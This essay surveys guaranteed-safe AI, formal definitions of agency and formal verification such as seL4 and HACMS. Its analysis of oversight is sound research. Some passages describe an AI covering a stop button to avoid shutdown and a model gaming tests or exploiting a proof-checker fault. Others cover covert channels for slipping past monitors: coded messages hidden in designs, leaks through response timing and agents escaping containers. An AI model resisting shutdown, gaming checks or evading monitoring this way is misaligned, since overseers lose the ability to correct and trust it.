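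In our example, suppose s is 0.5 and the input is 0.1. The model predicts 0.35 and the device moves to 0.40, so a monitor with perfect sensors detects the wrong coefficient before any harm occurs. But if the device starts at s = 1 with an input of 0.5, the first mismatch is the step to 1.1, and the alarm comes too late. Imperfect sensors delay the alarm further. If each reading can be off by 0.03, the monitor must ignore mismatches of up to 0.045 to avoid false alarms. It is then certain to detect the error only when a step starts from above 0.9, and that step can already take the device to 1.04.

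An alarm is useful only if the system has something safe to do next. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can just switch off the controller of a moving car, so they want a trustworthy backup. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple one. The verifier checks only that the simple controller could still rescue the system a few steps ahead. If the simple controller would soon be unable to do so, it takes over at once.

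This seems the most convincing of the remedies, because the backup can rely on much weaker assumptions. Suppose the backup always pushes the state towards zero with an input of size 0.5. If it takes over while s is between −1 and 1, it keeps s there for any coefficient from 0 to 1.5, which is three times the modelled value. The original certificate allowed no increase above the modelled value. But the design needs a safe fallback and enough time to use it, and there is none once an agent has emailed a patient's records to a stranger, because a backup controller can't recall them.

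Hatfield-Dodds approves of run-time monitoring but remarks that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe AI". It is a weaker criticism of the engineering, because the guarantee holds only if a condition is met, and the monitor tests part of that condition.

### The map that nobody can prove

Capucci and Myers's transfer rule assumes a simulation map from the detailed system to the model. In the rule, the system and the model are both mathematical machines with known update rules, so a mathematician can prove that the map respects those update rules, but a real device does not come with an update rule to use in such a proof.

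Dalrymple and colleagues use a more general condition, which they call a sound abstraction. Let f be the system's own dynamics, g the model's dynamics and r a relation that matches states of the system to states of the model. The condition is

(f, then r) ⪯ (r, then g)

Each step the system takes, translated into the model's terms, must be one the model allows. To prove this, we need f. Measurements can't prove it, because the system may behave differently in an untested state, but a single measured step that the model forbids would refute it.

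The most ambitious world models are proven simplifications of physics, and for these the laws of physics serve as f. Researchers then need to assume only that the device obeys those laws and that they have described it and its surroundings correctly. The second assumption is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that also depends on facts about human cells. They also expect the computations to be immense.

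In practice, engineers usually fit a model to data. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound, so the robot's success shows that the model is useful without giving any guarantee.

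Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and that the machine has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie certificates to systems. This can show that nobody has swapped the software or the certificate, but not that the coefficient is 0.5.

### Whether the specification captures the harm

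Even a perfect model of the world leaves open which outcomes count as harmful. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, we would need a model of what its readers will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They also warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when people optimise for it. A specification based on a stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary use but fail once a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it.

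The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision, but nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Ammann also prefers specifications that forbid certain states over ones that try to capture everything people value. Outsiders can read and challenge a list of forbidden states, though it doesn't protect against a danger that everyone has overlooked.

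An AI system might also hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification, such as a coded message in the details of an engineering design. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Over 20 uses, that still allows about a million different messages. Most engineering tasks have many solutions, and for these Ammann would accept a limit on how much choice the system has. With 1,024 acceptable designs, the system could convey ten bits each time.

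### People and other AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the verifier check a whole range of possible human behaviour, but the wider the range, the more it restricts a self-driving car. For example, if a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the road and the model lets people walk at up to 2 metres per second, the car must be able to stop within one second, which limits it to about 22 km/h with firm braking. If people may also run at 5 metres per second, the limit falls to about 9 km/h. A car that had to be safe whatever people did would hardly move in a city, so modellers have to assume that people act somewhat sensibly, and that assumption is sometimes wrong.

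People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers who are used to autonomous cars may become more aggressive around them, and present this as a weakness of road tests. Any world model built before the cars arrived has the same weakness. Institutions pose the same problem on a larger scale, since a bank or a ministry may rewrite its rules because of what an AI system does.

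Persuasion is even harder to model. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, but conceded that nobody knows a good value for N and that an AI system could leak more information through the time it takes to answer.

Modellers can treat other AI systems as attackers that may send anything through the permitted channels. Omohundro argues that proofs about the software are enough if an attacker can use only those channels. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. An AI system that can talk to the operators has another channel, and the verifier would need a theory of persuasion to model it.

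### What the critics and defenders disagree about

Dickson's central claim is that any proofs will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The essay's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved anything about the landing.

Dickson also accused advocates of promising failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe correctly replied that the 2024 position paper allows probabilistic specifications. But this does not refute the central claim, because a bound of 1% depends on the model just as much as a bound of 0% does.

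Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because a dangerous system needs a model that is accurate only along the path it takes, while a guarantee has to cover every path.

Proponents' better reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, and would rather people listed the threats directly and argued about each one. A formal model does let a computer search for combinations of events that nobody listed, which is an advantage in a field with a good theory, but without one the search covers only the modellers' guesses.

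The most damaging criticism concerns scope. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann herself thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on the actions of individual people. But she argues that many narrow applications can add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage from a rogue AI system. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could be done under such proofs, and the post gives no estimate.

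Omohundro goes further, arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe and that powerful AI will find the system's flaws. This argument is a strong reason to want proofs, but it isn't evidence that anyone can obtain them for the systems that matter most.

### From software to conversation

The table ranks application areas by how well a model can cover what happens, starting with the best case.

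| Area | What supports the model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and protocols | The program is itself a formal object | Hardware faults, attacks through unmodelled channels |
| Chips and firmware | Engineers build them from a formal design | Manufacturing defects, physical tampering |
| Power grids, aircraft, industrial plants | Known physics, measured coefficients, backup controllers | Wear, extreme conditions, operators' mistakes |
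| Supply chains, traffic, hospital scheduling | Set procedures, large numbers that average out | Strikes, panics, changed incentives |
| Biology, epidemics, climate | Partial theories, cautious bounds on some questions | Unknown mechanisms, people's reactions |
| Conversation, persuasion, politics | Very little | Most of what people do in response |

Software comes first because a program's source code specifies exactly what each step does, so modellers have no coefficients to estimate. Progress has also been fast. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems asked to write code with a machine-checked proof succeeded in 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and AI has become much better at proofs since.

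Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling and specification. If that is right, better AI will strengthen the top of the table and do little for the bottom. Ammann expects AI assistants to also draft models and find counterexamples, while people audit the results. This could help a lot with grids and supply chains, where experts can recognise a wrong equation, but less with persuasion, where there is no accepted theory to check a model against.

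The table's order matches the Safeguarded AI programme's move towards cybersecurity, although Dalrymple gave a different reason for the move. He told ARIA that the programme needed to make an impact sooner and that feedback comes faster in information technology. Ammann's thesis still lists epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics as possible later applications, but it suggests that verifiers there may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could expose contradictions in an epidemic model, but it would not bound the number of people who fall ill.

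## Formal definitions of agency and their use for safety

A world model describes an AI system's surroundings. Researchers taking the third route from the mathematics to safety want to describe the system itself just as exactly, especially what makes it an agent. Agents worry safety researchers because a system that competently pursues a goal may do so in ways its designers didn't foresee. It may also gather resources or resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. A good definition might let developers test whether a trained system is an agent, identify its goals and predict its behavior.

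### Whoever sets the parameter

In a parametrised lens, the parameter is the input that a learner or agent controls. Capucci and colleagues base their account of agency on this, defining an agent as whatever supplies the parameter in the forward pass and receives the feedback in the backward pass. In the one-weight model p·x, gradient descent supplies p and receives the gradient, so gradient descent is the agent and controls the network.

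Their remark that agency belongs to the model of a system follows from the algebra. The function p·x multiplies two numbers. The agent is whoever sets the weight if we call p the parameter, or whoever supplies the data if we call x the parameter. The function is the same either way, so we could not determine which label is right by experimenting on it.

Modellers also decide how many agents there are. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and a discriminator scores how unlike real images they look. Capucci and colleagues describe these networks as two players, with the generator lowering the score by gradient descent and the discriminator raising it by gradient ascent. Their diagram contains two copies of the discriminator, one for real images and one for fakes, which become a single player when they share weights.

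For players in a game, they add a goal in the form of a *selection relation*. Let X be the set of possible moves and R the set of outcomes. A context is a function k: X → R that gives the outcome of each move. The selection relation lists the pairs (x, k) for which the player accepts the move x in the context k. A player who maximises a payoff accepts x if

k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every other move x′.

Two players' relations combine into one that accepts a pair of moves only if each player accepts their own move, given the other's. The accepted pairs are the Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing only their own move.

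The number of players can change what the theory predicts. Suppose two departments of a firm each decide whether to share their customer contacts. If both share, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 1. If only one shares, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. If each department is its own player, both refuse, because refusing earns more whatever the other does. If one player controls both decisions and maximises total earnings, both departments share and earn 6 together. Capucci and colleagues work through this game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in both forms. Their theory handles this better than the older theory of *open games*, which treated an agent and a decision as the same thing and so had trouble with one agent who makes several decisions.

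An open game has a play function, which turns each strategy into a lens, and a best-response function, which picks out the strategies that do well in each context. Smithe (2021), in *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, wanted to connect these games to physical systems like brains and computers. Smithe's *cybernetic system* is a game together with a machine that plays it, and the machine must have a resting state that maximises a measure of fitness. But the condition as printed requires only that the resting state be no fitter than an equilibrium strategy. A broken machine could satisfy that, so the inequality presumably should run the other way. The room and working thermostat from the earlier example fail both versions because they have no resting state, which is an odd result for a definition of a cybernetic system.

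### Controllers of a model

Smithe's later definition comes from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism uses a model of the world both to explain what it senses and to choose actions that bring about what it expects. Such a model is called a generative model. An agent, for Smithe (2024), in *Structured Active Inference*, consists of a generative model and a controller for that model. The controller is a Moore machine whose state is a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the states of the model. It has two maps:

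- policy: belief, observation ↦ action
- inference: belief, observation ↦ new belief

The model takes actions as input and outputs observations, and the controller does the reverse. The agent can therefore connect the two in a loop and run them without outside input to predict what would happen if it acted in a certain way. The real environment may behave differently from the model.

Taken literally, the definition is too loose because it specifies the inputs and outputs of the two maps but not how well the maps work. A controller that ignored every observation and always chose the same action would qualify. The definition is also too strict because it requires the controller's states to be all the probability distributions over some set. A set with one element has only one distribution, and any larger set has infinitely many. A thermostat has exactly two states, so it can at best approximate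 such a controller. The same is true of a digital computer with limited memory, since it has finitely many states.

Smithe's *typed policy* has a clearer use. The actions available to an agent can depend on its current state, and a policy is well typed if every action in it is available when the agent would take it. For example, a program can write to a file only after opening it, so a type checker could reject the plan "write, then open" before anything runs. The checker would accept a plan to open the file and erase its contents, unless the designer had left erasing out of the interface.

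Goals would be *predicates*, formal statements that are true or false of a system in its surroundings. Smithe hopes that managers could pass these goals down to the agents below them, and that a safety check could determine which goals an agent may pursue. But the only predicate-like structure in the paper is a starting distribution over the model's states, and Smithe describes the paper as an announcement of work in progress.

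The mathematics of how systems form beliefs is more developed than that of how they act. In *Compositional Active Inference I* (2022), Smithe proved that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence, composes like a lens, so a system whose model has several stages can invert each stage separately and join the results. Smithe left the account of how such a system acts to a later paper in the series.

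| Work | Worked out | Announced or informal |
|---|---|---|
| Capucci and colleagues | Parametrised optics, selection relations, the rule for combining players | Diagrams that show players' goals as parts of the system |
| Smithe, 2021 | A definition of a cybernetic system | Most proofs, interacting systems |
| Smithe, 2022 | How Bayesian updates compose | Action |
| Smithe, 2024 | A definition of an agent, a recipe for agents that manage others | Goals as predicates, verification of policies |

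### Reading a machine as a decision-maker

Researchers in a rival line of work start from a machine and ask when we may describe it as having beliefs and goals. In 2021 Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor worked out when a machine's states can stand for beliefs. They can if we can assign a probability distribution to each state so that, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule requires. The states don't have to be distributions themselves, as they do in Smithe's definition.

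Biehl and Virgo (2022) added goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with a hidden state, imperfect observations and a reward for each action. They define an agent as a Moore machine paired with a POMDP, where the machine's states represent correctly updated beliefs about the hidden state and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs.

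Their example is a machine whose state m lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. If m is 0.5, the machine chooses action 2, after which the hidden state is 1 with probability 0.45. Its next observation has a probability of 0.9 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

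and the machine's update rule also gives 0.648. The goal attached to this machine contains a slip, however. When m is 1, the machine chooses action 2, which pays 0, over action 1, which pays 4, and nothing that follows makes up the difference. The choice makes sense only if the listed payoffs are costs, as the title of the 1978 paper behind the example suggests.

A deeper problem is that the observer may choose any hidden world. For any deterministic Moore machine with finitely many inputs, the observer can choose an imaginary copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and set the reward to 1 when the machine's action equals the copy's output and 0 otherwise. The machine's state always matches the copy's, so its beliefs are exactly right and its outputs always earn the full reward. By this definition, every such machine is an agent whose goal is to do what it does, including a rock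 if we model it as a machine with a constant output.

We can also ascribe opposite goals to the same machine. The thermostat signals "on" below 20 degrees and "off" otherwise. This is the best policy if it believes that "on" heats the room and aims to bring the temperature back across 20 degrees. It is also the best policy if the thermostat believes that "on" cools the room and aims to keep the temperature on whichever side of 20 it is. Biehl and Virgo allow both descriptions because they deliberately require only that an agent's beliefs be consistent, not that they be true. If the beliefs also had to be true, the second description would be ruled out whenever "on" really heats the room.

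*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same programme, no longer uses the machine's internal state and interprets only its outward behaviour. This approach suits systems whose inner workings are secret or unreadable.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This definition removes most of the difficulty with the rock. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

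Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. Cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and let the mouse learn this, the two numbers change places and the mouse goes left. This shows that the mouse's movement is a decision.

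A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, but it would stop adapting if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese. Its position therefore matters only as a means. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, and that the experimenters can make the necessary changes and let the agents learn of them.

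The labels still depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the cheese, the algorithm may label the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame.

### Systems that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent by how well it achieves goals. The agent receives each goal as an instruction, such as "reach A, then B" or "do either this or that". The depth n of a goal is the number of sequential steps it requires. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

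They prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover a world model from it. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose we want to know how often pressing a switch lights a lamp. We ask the agent to choose between two goals for its next 50 presses: lighting the lamp more than r times, or lighting it at most r times. We repeat the question for different values of r. If the agent's choice changes at about r = 25, we can infer a probability of about one half.

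With P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the error bound is about 0.10, so we learn only that the probability is between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require goals about 5,000 steps deep. If P is 0.001, the bound for n = 50 is about 0.0065, more than six times the probability. The recovered model might therefore leave the event out completely, so a verifier looking for rare disasters would need more than this theorem provides.

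Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete observations.

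The result resembles one from cybernetics. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that the controller acts deterministically, so a controller that does the same thing in every state would count as a model. Their theorem avoids this problem by recovering probabilities that an observer can check against the environment. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have a world model.

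### A thermostat, a chess program, a language model and a firm

The table applies each definition to four systems. For the categorical work it uses parametrised optics with selection relations, and Smithe's definition of 2024.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Trained language model | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capucci and colleagues | Agent, but so is the room | The program in play, the optimiser in training | The optimiser, the user or the model | One agent or several |
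| Smithe, 2024 | Only if we add a model and beliefs | Approximately | Approximately, if we can identify its beliefs | A manager with agents inside it |
| Biehl and Virgo | Agent, with opposite possible goals | Agent, but not with winning as its goal | Agent if deterministic, perhaps with a trivial goal | Agent if we model it as a deterministic machine |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Only if it can respond to new rules | Often, for changes it can learn about from its prompt | Agent |
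| Richens and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered if it only plays to win | Only if it meets the competence condition | Only in a simple, unchanging environment |

Someone at the 2021 summit asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Parametrised optics allow both answers, since each one's output is the other's input. Kenton and colleagues decide by checking whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Counting the designers as part of the agent is surprising, but it explains where a simple device's apparent purpose comes from.

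For a chess program, the boundary between the agent and what it controls changes between training and play. While gradient descent adjusts the program's weights, the optimiser is the agent and the program is what it controls. When the program plays, it chooses the moves and becomes the agent. Smithe's typed policies suit chess because the legal moves depend on the position, but a well-typed program can still lose every game. Biehl and Virgo require an agent to behave optimally for its goal. No practical program plays perfect chess, so their definition rules out winning as the program's goal and leaves only artificial goals.

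Trained language models are the most disputed case. We can describe the same computation in three ways: with the model's weights as the parameter and the training algorithm as the agent, with its prompt as the parameter and the user as the agent, or with its replies as the parameter and the model as the agent. In 2022 Kenton and colleagues judged that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training stops, because it can no longer adapt. But many current language models can adapt without retraining. If we write in the prompt that the command for saving a file now deletes it, and the model stops using the command, it has passed the test for that change. It may fail for a change nobody tells it about, so whether it counts as an agent depends on which changes the testers try.

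For the firm, the choice between one agent and several determined whether contacts were shared. Smithe does not have to choose, because a manager agent can contain lower-level agents and still present a single interface to the outside. Kenton and colleagues count a firm as an agent because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. But their algorithm merges any agents that share a goal. In one of their examples, it wrongly identifies a person and a robot as a single agent, and it would do the same to employees who all work purely for the firm's profit. If each department worked for its own bonus, the algorithm could identify several agents in the firm.

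### From a definition to a safer system

A definition makes AI safer only if developers also have a way to detect the defined property in a trained network, a theorem that connects the property to behaviour, and an intervention that changes the behaviour.

A simple example with a robot illustrates all four. The robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel. An operator presses a stop button before the delivery with probability p, in which case the robot gets no reward. The robot can cover the button before setting off, which reduces its reward by 1.

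We define the robot as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. To detect this, we train it once with p = 0.05 and again with p = 0.5, where p is the probability that the operator stops it if the button is left uncovered, and check whether it covers the button each time. The theorem is that a robot that maximises its average reward covers the button whenever p is above 0.1, because leaving it alone earns 10 × (1 − p) on average and covering it earns 9. As an intervention, we also give the robot a reward of 10 when the operator stops it. Leaving the button alone then always earns 10, so covering it is never worthwhile.

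The argument works because we know the reward and have assumed that the robot maximises it. We usually don't know what a large trained network aims at, or how consistently it pursues that aim. Even in the toy case, the intervention would backfire if delivering parcels took effort, because the robot would then do better by getting itself stopped.

| Definition | Detection | Theorem about behaviour | Intervention |
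|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Algorithm, correct under strong assumptions | Identifies decisions and goals, which researchers use to analyse incentives | Can expose an unsafe design on paper |
| Richens and colleagues | Algorithm, tested with 20 states | A competent policy contains a world model | Proposed |
| Biehl and Virgo | Described but not built | The machine acts optimally in the world we attribute to it | None |
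| Categorical definitions | None | Predicts the moves of players whose goals we already know | Typed policies, proposed |

Kenton and colleagues come closest to a complete chain. They re-examined a proposal for a safer content recommender. Recommenders may push users towards extreme views because extreme users click more predictably. In 2021 Tom Everitt, one of the group, and four other researchers had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. They had concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change those opinions. But if developers fit that model to past users, it already reflects how recommendations changed people. If people responded differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. By the definition, the system is therefore influencing its users in a goal-directed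 way. This result is useful because it overturns a judgment that a design was safe, but it comes from reasoning about a diagram, not from an experiment on a recommender.

Richens and colleagues have the strongest theorem, but it shows how to recover an agent's world model when its goals are known, while safety researchers usually worry about agents whose goals are unknown. They suggest that people could use the recovered model to check the agent's plans, which would help with the world models in the Safeguarded AI programme. The theorem does not prove that the agent itself uses the model to plan.

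Several categorical definitions complete the first step. The third is partly complete, since the rule for combining selection relations predicts how players will act once they have been described. None of the definitions provides a method for finding an agent in a trained network. Typed policies could avoid this problem, because a developer who builds the interface doesn't need to detect an agent. If the interface has no action for covering the button, the robot can't cover it. But software engineers already use permissions to restrict programs in this way, without needing a definition of agency.

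Whether a system passes a test for agency also doesn't determine whether it is safe. Suppose we train the robot with p = 0.5, so that it learns to cover the button, and then freeze its weights. If the operator later presses the button only 5% of the time, the robot still covers it. Nobody can stop the robot, yet it isn't an agent by the definition of Kenton and colleagues, because it has failed to adapt. They anticipate this problem and advise including the training process when looking for goals.

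### Detecting a property of a description

If agency is a property of how a system is described, critics can object that there is nothing in a network to detect. For example, nothing in the one-weight model marks p as the parameter and x as the data. A rule that applied only to agents would also encourage developers to avoid it by describing their products differently.

The objection is right about the label, but descriptions also imply predictions, some of which are false. If the two departments share their contacts, it is wrong to describe them as two selfish players with those payoffs. In an *actor-critic* system, used in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the reward for each action and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues accept as correct both a detailed description with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent that seeks reward. They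 reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system doesn't try to influence its reward.

Selection relations could support tests of this kind, because they list the moves a player accepts in every context, including contexts that have never occurred. Suppose we describe a thermostat as accepting whichever signal brings the room closest to 20 degrees. At 19 degrees with a heater, "on" leads to 20 and "off" leads to 18, so the description fits the thermostat's signal, "on". If we swap the heater for a cooler, "on" leads to 18 and "off" to 20. The description now predicts "off", but the thermostat still signals "on". Kenton and colleagues apply this test in different notation. Capucci and colleagues do not propose it, but nothing in their definition prevents it.

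Two descriptions of a system can agree on everything it has done so far but differ on what it will do after it learns something. A thermostat that aims to bring the temperature back across 20 degrees and one that aims to keep it from crossing send the same signals, because the second is wrong about what "on" does. If both learned that "on" heats the room, the first would carry on as before and the second would reverse its signals. An engineer could not tell from their earlier behaviour which one was in the room.

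## How the mathematics would reach AI systems in use

The theorems of compositional mathematics can prevent harm only if someone builds or runs something differently because of them. That could be a company that trains AI models, an operator of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, or someone who designs an institution's rules.

### AI developers

AI companies could adopt a categorical architecture, but they have little reason to while ordinary transformers keep improving. Even Symbolica, which set out to build such an architecture, now sells a tool that runs on other companies' models.

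When Dalrymple redirected the Safeguarded AI programme in 2025, he suggested an easier way for the mathematics to reach AI systems. He told ARIA that AI companies are eager for hard new training tasks, and that the programme's open-source tools could supply tasks such as verifying a firewall. A company could use these tasks without changing its architecture or sharing the programme's aims.

A model can cheat on a test more easily than on a proof. Suppose a model learns to write sorting programs, and testers try each program on three lists. A program that just stores the three answers will pass. If the model must prove that the output is in order for every possible input, storing answers no longer works. But a program that always returns an empty list still passes, because an empty list is in order. Whoever writes the task must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

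The software that checks proofs can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The fault was in an operation that cuts a piece out of a text. At an extremely distant position, the operation's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled program returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and anything can be "proved" from a contradiction. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, was not at fault. The false proof used an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean lists such axioms on request. Developers who reward models for proofs need to reject proofs that use this axiom, or they may train the models to look for similar faults.

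Better proof-writing by AI models would make verified software cheaper, but somebody still has to install that software where it can prevent harm.

### Operators of critical infrastructure

Formal methods are already used in this area. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system) that DARPA's HACMS programme used. It controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and a proof of about 480,000 lines. The main theorem is that the code does only what its specification allows. Further theorems establish that, on a correctly configured system, a program can't gain extra permissions or change data without permission.

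HACMS, which Fisher and colleagues managed, tested whether such proofs make vehicles harder to hack. At the start, professional attackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers replaced most of its software. They proved that the new version was free of a large class of memory errors, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motors. The attackers then had six weeks and all the source code, but could not break in remotely.

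In the next phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system with a camera program. This time the researchers gave the attackers full control of the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The researchers repeated the test on a Boeing helicopter, and later did so in flight with people on board. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Boeing's engineers did most of the work of adapting the helicopter, although they were not specialists in proof.

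Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years for design and programming, eleven for the proof and nine for improving the tools. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, gives a total of about 25 person-years and thinks it could repeat the work in under 10. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimates the kernel's cost, excluding the one-off investment in tools, at less than $400 per line, two to three times that of a comparable unverified kernel. The aircraft part of HACMS was an $18 million project lasting four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

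These proofs left out a good deal. HACMS assumed correct hardware and excluded physical attacks and radio jamming. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) warns that programs on seL4 might still pass secrets to each other through the timing of their actions, because the formal models don't include time.

The attackers inside the Linux partition were in much the same position as an AI agent trying to escape its container, so the test suggests that a verified kernel could help confine such an agent. But the camera program could still send false data to the mission software, which had to check everything it received. An AI agent's output is much harder to check if its job is to write software or advise people, and even a perfect partition would let bad advice through.

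Operators also need a reason to pay for verification. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would demand proofs and that suppliers would then use the same skills for products such as insulin pumps. They added that verification would become a better investment if software companies were liable for the damage their bugs cause. Another obstacle was the shortage of experts in formal methods, since a 2006 study had found fewer than 5,000 worldwide. PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, therefore aims its tools at ordinary software developers, according to a presentation by Collins Aerospace (2024).

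### Designers of institutions

In *AI of Theseus*, Zargham and Hedges propose a different use of the mathematics. They argue that people who design institutions usually treat human goals as fixed, even though values and circumstances change. An AI system also lacks some of the facts that matter to people, so people need a way to correct it while it is in use.

In their model, an AI system has an adjustable configuration φ and turns an input x into an output y:

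F: Φ × X → Y

Each person who sees a decision judges whether it is acceptable. The judgement can depend on circumstances z that the AI system doesn't know about and that the person may be unable to describe. After a series of judged decisions E, a mechanism g updates the configuration:

φ⁺ = g(φ, E)

This has the same form as the learners described earlier. F is the forward map of a parametrised lens and, like gradient descent, the mechanism is a Moore machine with state φ and input E. People's judgements replace the loss.

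Zargham and Hedges point out that updating after every complaint could make the system swing back and forth or open it to manipulation, while occasional updates could come too late. Suppose φ is the strictness of a content filter, currently 3, and ten users all want 5. If each complaint moves the setting by 1, ten complaints raise it to 13. Ten complaints in the other direction then return it to 3, and the cycle repeats. If each complaint moves it by 0.1, the first ten complaints raise it to 4 and the next ten raise it to 5, where it stays.

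The design is harder when users disagree. If three of the ten users want 8 instead, the second rule eventually moves the filter between 4.7 and 5.9. That range is narrow, but it never comes close to the 8 that the three users want. Zargham and Hedges therefore planned to study both stability and the representation of minorities.

The plan was to use existing software for *compositional game theory*, which builds models of strategic situations from smaller games. An institution designer would describe the rules in familiar terms, and the software would translate them into a control model and simulate it. The proposal promised a theory, usable software and empirical results, but none of these seems to have appeared publicly.

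Even with a good simulator, the designer would need somebody to let the mechanism change φ. A public body could allow this for the settings or instructions of a system it runs. If φ means the weights of a commercial model, the company that owns the model would have to agree.

### Dovetail's account of how theory helps

Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, the search for exact accounts of agents and their goals. In *How theory can help AI safety*, the group concedes that it is very hard to see how category theory papers would change what programmers at OpenAI type. It argues that people who look for such a direct link overlook other levels at which theory can help.

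A theory is most practical when it lets people calculate answers, as Newton's let him calculate the paths of projectiles. Dovetail doesn't expect agent foundations to do this, but formal methods have spread furthest through this kind of calculation. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that automatic solvers run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's online storage. Fisher and colleagues describe a Facebook tool that checks each proposed code change in under ten minutes. It proves only that certain common errors are absent, but programmers don't have to write any proofs.

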